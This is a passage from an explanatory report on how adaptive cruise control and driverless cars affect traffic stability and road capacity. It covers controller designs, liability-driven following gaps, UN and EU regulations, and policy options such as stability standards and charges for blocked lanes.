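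A car can also gain stability by changing how its gap depends on speed. In the standard control law, the time gap *T* affects both capacity and stability. A designer can separate these effects by making the desired gap a nonlinear function of speed. Stability then depends on the slope of that function at the current speed instead of on *T*.

The unstable car in the stability section, with both gains at 0.2, aims for a gap of 10 m plus 1.5 times its speed in metres per second, which is 47.5 m at 90 km/h. If it aimed instead for 10 m plus 0.06 times the square of its speed, the gap at 90 km/h and the capacity would stay the same, but the slope of the desired gap against speed would be 3.0 seconds, well above the 2.32 that string stability requires. When the leader slowed, the desired gap would shrink by twice as much, so the follower would have less distance to recover.

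This gain is limited to high speeds. Below about 70 km/h the car is unstable again, and below 45 km/h it is less stable than with the original rule. Above 90 km/h its gap is longer than before, which reduces capacity. The calculation also ignores delay. A usable rule would need a different shape at low speed, where most of the harm from stop-and-go waves occurs.

A controller can also adjust its gap to the state of the traffic, as in the jam-avoiding ACC that Kesting and colleagues simulated. Donà and colleagues suggest a car that compares the speeds of the two vehicles ahead. It would keep a longer gap when the speeds differ, because a disturbance is probably approaching, and a shorter one when they match. Long gaps reduce capacity, so the car should keep them only briefly.

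The CIRCLES cars are the closest thing to a road test of this idea, because their software could switch between three gap settings. But the software changed the maximum speed at the same time, and the published results do not separate the effect of the gap setting from that of the maximum speed.

### Looking two cars ahead

Multianticipation, which means responding to vehicles beyond the one directly ahead, gives a car earlier warning. Radar can sometimes detect the second vehicle ahead from signals that reflect around the one in between. Tesla has used this method since 2016, and Donà and colleagues confirmed that it works on a 2021 Model 3. When the first of three cars braked at 110 km/h, the Tesla at the back responded even though the driver in the middle reacted very late. The researchers found that Tesla had tuned the function mainly for safety.

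The proposed controller adds a second copy of the ACC law that responds to the second vehicle ahead, with half the weight. This works better than raising the gains by half. According to the same equations, the typical car, at its 1.75-second gap, no longer amplifies any oscillation if both vehicles ahead change speed together.

A designer can use the extra damping for stability or for capacity. Donà and colleagues calculate that if the car only has to be as stable as the original, it can shorten its gap from 1.75 to about 1.05 seconds, which raises theoretical capacity at 100 km/h from about 1,800 to 2,700 vehicles an hour. But the original car was string unstable, so a lane of these cars would still amplify disturbances and probably couldn't sustain that flow. For full string stability, the equations give a minimum gap of about 1.6 seconds and a capacity of about 1,910 vehicles an hour,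 compared with 2.7 seconds and 1,210 vehicles for the ordinary ACC car. The 1.6-second gap is still longer than the 1.4-second average that Donà and colleagues cite for human drivers.

They also ran 9,600 simulations of 15-car platoons with varied settings, each following a leader whose mild speed changes came from real recordings. The platoon as a whole stopped amplifying disturbances only when about 60% of the cars used multianticipation. There were already fewer simulated crashes and smoother driving when 20% of the cars used it, although the simulations left out automatic emergency braking.

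Multianticipation needs no radio or cooperation from other makers, so its benefit begins with the first car that has it. It depends on how reliably radar can detect a hidden vehicle. The team had no measurements of this, so they assumed extra noise and delay.

### Radio links between cars

Cooperative ACC (CACC) can supply the acceleration of the car ahead, which radar detects only late. If the leader starts braking at 2 m/s², half a second later it is only 1 m/s slower and 25 cm closer, so the unstable controller with both gains at 0.2 would command just 0.25 m/s² of braking. If the leader transmits its acceleration, the follower can start braking at nearly the leader's rate as soon as the message arrives.

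CACC could increase capacity more than the other remedies, to about 4,000 vehicles an hour in the earlier simulation, and Milanés and Shladover found that it could also stabilise real cars. But the car ahead needs compatible equipment, and the follower must be able to widen its gap safely if messages stop. Donà and colleagues list further obstacles, including privacy, cyberattacks and the lack of common standards, and describe the share of connected cars as negligible.

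### Gaps that attract other drivers

All four remedies are meant to stop a car from amplifying disturbances. A car that also absorbs waves caused by other cars, as in the CIRCLES test, needs a gap ahead of it that other drivers may move into. People already cut in front of ACC platoons and Waymo cars, which leave much shorter gaps than 53 m. Each cut-in shortens the gap, and the controlled car has to slow down to restore it, which can start a new disturbance.

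Stern and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that FollowerStopper no longer had a large gap once the wave was gone. A wave-damping car therefore needs most of its extra space at first, or when a new wave arrives. This argument is weaker on a motorway, where the car would need that space repeatedly because new waves keep coming from ahead. *Virtual Rings on Highways* argues that drivers are less likely to overtake a car whose controller takes their interests into account, but its analysis covers only one lane.

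A controller must limit the gap to the vehicle ahead, because a car that drives 5 km/h slower than its leader falls another 83 m behind every minute and soon becomes a moving bottleneck. An earlier version of the CIRCLES controller had to accelerate once its gap exceeded both 120 m and six seconds. The version on the Nissans could not measure the gap and could detect only whether there was a vehicle within about 80 m, so it relied on its training and the target speed to avoid falling too far back.

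### Slower journeys and lower flow

Drivers behind a wave-damping car may save fuel but arrive later. In the CIRCLES simulation of a stop-and-go wave with 4% of cars controlled, a 10 km journey took about 12 seconds longer and used 0.11 to 0.14 litres less fuel. Many people would accept that, particularly since smoother traffic also means less braking. The motorway test did not show whether the trade-off was as good in real traffic.

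The effect on throughput is even less certain. Throughput fell slightly in parts of the ring experiment. It rose 15% in the simulated bottleneck, but this is not strong evidence that the controllers increase throughput. The lead car in that simulation replays a recorded trip, so the result shows how well the cars behind keep up, but not whether more of them would get through a real lane closure.

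### Controllers outside their intended conditions

The CIRCLES team found in simulation that their neural network for low speeds worked well in congestion but cut the average speed of free-flowing traffic from 72 mph to between 47 and 52 mph. They therefore trained a separate network for speeds above 60 mph and made the car switch between the two.

Training can also produce a controller that copes with new conditions. Jang and colleagues describe a simulation of a Californian motorway in which a neural network controlling 10% of cars cut average fuel use by 25% without reducing throughput. The researchers had trained the network with traffic ahead moving at 18 km/h. It performed about as well as FollowerStopper at other speeds, although FollowerStopper was given the correct speed and the network relied on the cars' own sensors.

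The road test had problems that the simulations left out. Small GPS errors made some stationary cars appear to be travelling the wrong way, which could switch the controller off in the traffic it was meant to calm. The server faults left cars without current target speeds. But a controller may not need the server much. In ten simulated traffic scenarios, a related controller cut energy use by 16.6% with live information about the road ahead, and a version that imitated it using only the car's own sensors cut it by 14.5%.

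## Why makers choose such settings, and what rules require

Carmakers could adopt several of these remedies on their own, but they would earn little by doing so. A buyer on a test drive notices harsh braking or an alarmingly short gap, but can't see the effect on traffic ten cars back. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo and colleagues point out that ACC counts as a comfort feature and that the driver is responsible for supervising it, so makers had no legal requirements to meet before selling it. They add that vehicle regulations usually leave out effects on traffic.

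Buyers don't always favour long gaps, because other drivers cut in ahead of a car that leaves plenty of room, which can annoy its owner. The ACC systems in the track tests offered both short and long settings. The short settings amplified speed changes most and the long ones took up the most road, but owners aren't charged for either effect.

### The duty to be able to stop

Crashes, unlike delays, can cost a maker a great deal of money. Scott Le Vine and colleagues, whose junction simulations appeared earlier, build on this point in a study of American law, starting from a common-law rule called Assured Clear Distance Ahead. The rule requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see. In most states, courts presume that a driver who hits the car in front was negligent.

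Human drivers routinely break this rule. New York advises a two-second gap and Florida four seconds, but people regularly follow much more closely. On an unlit road at night, a driver who obeyed the rule strictly could go no faster than about 32 km/h.

A maker whose cars followed as closely as human drivers do would be in a weaker legal position than a human driver after a crash. Its code would show that the short gap was deliberate, and the car's sensor records would leave little doubt about what happened. A court might also have less sympathy for a company that can afford large damages. Passengers gain almost nothing from following closely, so Le Vine and colleagues expect a prudent maker to keep a longer gap, which reduces road capacity.

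The length of that gap follows from the stopping distances of the two cars:

headway = *L*/*v* + delay + (*v*/2) × (1/follower's braking − 1/leader's braking)

Here *L* is the car length, which the study sets at 5.8 m, and the delay before the follower brakes is 0.4 seconds. The table gives the study's capacities at 113 km/h (70 mph), with the time gaps that the equation implies.

| What the car must be able to do | Its own hardest braking | Time gap | Vehicles per hour |
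|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind a car that brakes at 8.6 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² | 1.7 s | 1,893 |
| Stop for a stationary object that the car ahead was hiding | 8.6 m/s² | 2.2 s | 1,501 |
| Stop behind a braking car as gently as a high-speed train | 0.5 m/s² | 27 s | 132 |
| Stop behind a braking car in all but one in a million emergencies | 8.0 m/s² | 0.7 s | 4,217 |

Whether the first two rows represent a loss depends on the figure used for human driving. The study's two models of human driving give 1,400 and 2,470 vehicles an hour at this speed. The lower figure counts only the flow at which nobody has to slow down, so using it overstates how well automated cars perform. The human average of about 2,050 at 105 km/h, from the track-test comparisons, is a better baseline. At that speed, the equation gives about 1,970 vehicles an hour for the first row and 1,570 for the second, losses of 4% and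 23%.

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether courts would apply the stricter duty of stopping for a hidden object. Courts excuse drivers who hit something that suddenly moves into their path, but that exception wouldn't obviously cover debris already in the lane.

The last row weakens the claim that a legal duty to stop must reduce capacity. A car prepared to brake close to its physical limit can follow very closely and still meet the duty if the car ahead brakes. Its passengers would feel such braking only in an emergency, although the driver behind would then have to stop just as hard. A car needs a long gap partly because it is set to brake more gently in an emergency.

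Cars on the road offer mixed support for the liability argument. Some ACC systems keep gaps of 0.6 to 0.9 seconds on their shortest setting, far below the 1.7 seconds in the table. But the driver selects that gap and remains responsible under the UN rules on driver assistance published by EUR-Lex. In a driverless car the company selects the gap, and Waymo's cars did keep longer headways than human drivers. But their median was about 3.5 seconds, and the equation requires only 1.4 to 1.6 seconds at 36 km/h, so a duty to be able to stop can't by itself explain headways that long.

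American law does little to discourage cautious settings. New York and California prohibit driving that impedes traffic, but both make an exception when safety requires slowing down. A company can usually argue that its car's caution falls within that exception.

### Minimum gaps and lane capacity

ISO 15622, the ACC standard, covers such a wide range of time gaps that knowing a car complies barely helps predict its effect on traffic. If each car takes up 7 m, including the gap it leaves when stopped, a lane at 100 km/h could carry about 3,420 vehicles an hour at the shortest time gap, 0.8 seconds, and 1,470 at the longest, 2.2 seconds.

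*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is more specific. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorway-type roads, and sets minimum gaps for speeds up to 60 km/h. The table converts the gaps for cars into lane capacity, assuming each car is 5 m long. For comparison, the last column shows the capacity with human drivers who keep a 1.2-second gap plus a 2 m jam spacing.

| Speed | Minimum time gap | Minimum distance | Highest capacity under the rule | Capacity with human drivers |
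|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 1,240 | 970 |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 1,710 | 1,460 |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 1,890 | 1,760 |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 1,950 | 1,970 |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 1,940 | 2,110 |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 1,890 | 2,220 |

In slow traffic, the rule allows cars to follow more closely than these human drivers do, but at 60 km/h it reduces capacity by 15%. Because the minimum gap increases with speed, a lane of such cars can't carry more than about 1,950 vehicles an hour at any speed in the table.

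The lengthening gap does help string stability, as do the speed-dependent gaps in the previous section. Between 50 and 60 km/h, the minimum distance grows by 5.9 m as speed rises by 2.8 m/s, a slope of 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a car with a constant 1.6-second gap.

Above 60 km/h, the car must keep the minimum distance that national law sets. In France that is at least two seconds, according to CEDR, the association of European road directors. At 100 km/h, a lane of cars obeying that rule could carry about 1,650 vehicles an hour, a third fewer than with the human drivers in the table. Austria's rule, which resembles the American one, requires drivers to be able to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. But the specific penalties listed in the Austrian government's guide, *Safety distance* (oesterreich.gv.at), apply only to gaps of 0.4 seconds or less.

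Human drivers can therefore ignore the official distance at little risk, but a maker that wants approval has to program its vehicles to keep it. So the conflict that Le Vine and colleagues describe can arise in Europe even if nobody sues.

Regulation 157 also mentions string instability, which it defines as a following vehicle amplifying a speed disturbance from the vehicle in front. After a cut-in or a slowdown, the car must restore its gap without harsh braking, using "strategies aiming to address significant string instability". The original 2021 text, reproduced by Lexploria, did not include that phrase. A working group raised the issue while extending the rule to higher speeds, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

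Neither the clause nor the definition gives a figure for "significant", so an approval authority has to decide whether 5% or 20% growth in a disturbance per car is too much. The regulation is more exact about ordinary lane changes, in which the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². The string-instability clause doesn't apply to ordinary ACC, which is in far more cars.

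### Rules for driverless cars

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by "avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic", in a way that puts safety first. A car that can't continue must stop in the safest possible place, taking account of the traffic around it, and may move again only after its own checks or a remote operator confirm that the problem is gone. This protects people but can prolong a blockage, and the regulation sets no limit on how long a blockage may last.

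The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is worded more strongly for cars that park themselves, which makers must design to avoid "any negative effect" on traffic flow. But these cars drive at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas, where they can do little harm to traffic. For other driverless cars, the EU still limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. That limit probably does more to contain a mass stoppage than the clause on traffic flow.

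A broader set of UN rules is close to taking effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them in June 2026. They include Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, which the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

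Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the regulation deals with unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain proposed guidance on it in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, a car may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. This is sensible, because all vehicles do these things. But the proposal doesn't specify how strongly a car may amplify a slowdown or how long it may block a lane.

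The drafters chose to rely more on a maker's safety management, written safety case and in-service reports than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach suits cars that meet many different situations, but it gives inspectors no common standard for judging traffic flow.

Stops in live lanes could also go unreported under the rules. A proposal for further guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lists stopping in the lane as a possible way to end a fallback manoeuvre. In April the engineering body SAE noted that the draft required no report when a car completes such a manoeuvre but stops in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The robotaxis that stopped on Wuhan's ring roads may have done this. The UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according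 to a request on GlobalAutoRegs. It therefore has time to add a requirement to report such stops.

The United States belongs to a different UN agreement, which has a parallel global technical regulation. The law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Countries that signed the agreement are expected to start bringing some or all of the text into national law, but can decline if they give reasons (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

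Britain is still writing its rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that one of them requires cars to follow traffic law and the Highway Code. The Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, so a car that does so will leave more room than many drivers do.

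The principles cover five themes, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Traffic flow isn't one of them, though "interaction with other road users" could include it. The consultation closed in September, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

California's definition of a stoppage event determines which stops a company must report, but it doesn't limit how many stops the company's cars may make. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. But the state's ban on impeding traffic has an exception for safety, which a company could invoke for many fallback stops.

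Orders from officials can also cause driverless vehicles to stop. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the state's proposed rules, describes police or road officials sending driverless lorries off a closed motorway. If the alternative route is outside the area a lorry was designed for, the lorry may have to stop in a minimal risk condition and could block the diversion.

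### The case for and against a string-stability requirement

After their tests at ZalaZONE, Ciuffo and colleagues proposed legal requirements for string stability and a general duty not to disrupt the normal flow of traffic. Both would apply to ordinary ACC and to any future automated system. The clauses in Regulation 157 and the EU rules meet part of this proposal, but they do not cover ordinary ACC.

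A car's result in a platoon test can depend on its place in the platoon, as may have happened with the Toyota at ZalaZONE. Testing one car behind a computer-controlled leader avoids this problem and fits the UN definition of string instability, which involves only two vehicles. The tester would still have to repeat the test at several speeds and on every gap setting, with slow oscillations as well as sudden braking.

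The measurements also need to be precise. Over 20 cars, growth of 1% per car enlarges a disturbance by 22%, while damping of 1% per car shrinks it by 18%. Yet if the leader's speed swings by 10 km/h, the swings of these two followers differ by only 0.2 km/h. A looser limit, such as 5% growth per car, would be easier to enforce, and the two Lincolns that Shi and Li tested would still have failed it on every setting.

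More seriously, makers could pass a stability test by lengthening the gap to the car ahead, which reduces capacity, when strengthening the controller's gains would not. A stability requirement should therefore also set the longest gap at which a car may pass. That maximum must be no shorter than the minimum following distances that national rules require.

A duty to keep traffic moving could also conflict with safety. A company penalised for delays might shorten its cars' gaps too far or let them cross a dark junction without confirmation. The EU rules put safety first, and Regulation 157 still allows harsh braking in an emergency. Requiring cars to damp speed changes would conflict less with safety, because the short-gap platoons at ZalaZONE that amplified slowdowns also came closer to collisions.

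### Standards, published data and charges

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to charge for the harm. This could work for blocked lanes, because a single vehicle causes the blockage and someone can time the stop. EU rules already require a driverless car to record where it begins a fallback manoeuvre and comes to a stop, and when, to within a second.

Suppose an hour of delay costs each driver $20. On the example street in the section on stopped cars, a two-minute stop would cost other people about $7, a 15-minute stop $420 and a 30-minute stop $1,670. A flat rate per minute would overcharge for short stops or undercharge for long ones, so the rate should rise with time. The first few minutes could be free, so that a company pays for slow recovery and not for its car's decision to stop. A van driver who blocks the same lane for as long should pay the same. Blocking an ambulance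 needs a separate penalty, since $20 an hour doesn't reflect the harm.

Charging for long following gaps would be impractical. The car in the first section delayed 500 others by 0.6 seconds each, which did about $1.70 worth of harm, and only because there was a queue. Proving this would cost far more than the charge.

A cheaper option would be to test ACC models and publish the results for every setting. The tests could measure each model's time gaps and response time, and how much it amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead. Buyers might largely ignore the results, since the benefits go to the drivers behind them, but road authorities could use them in forecasts and companies could use them to choose fleet vehicles. For driverless cars, the most useful data would be the location and duration of every stop, which Waymo has so far kept confidential.

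A performance standard suits ACC better than a charge does, because it corrects the fault before the car is on the road and nobody has to trace delays to particular cars. But a regulator has to choose a limit without knowing what current models can achieve, since the track tests mostly used cars built in 2019 or earlier. Published tests of new models would show what limit is achievable, and a regulator could then require every new car to meet it.
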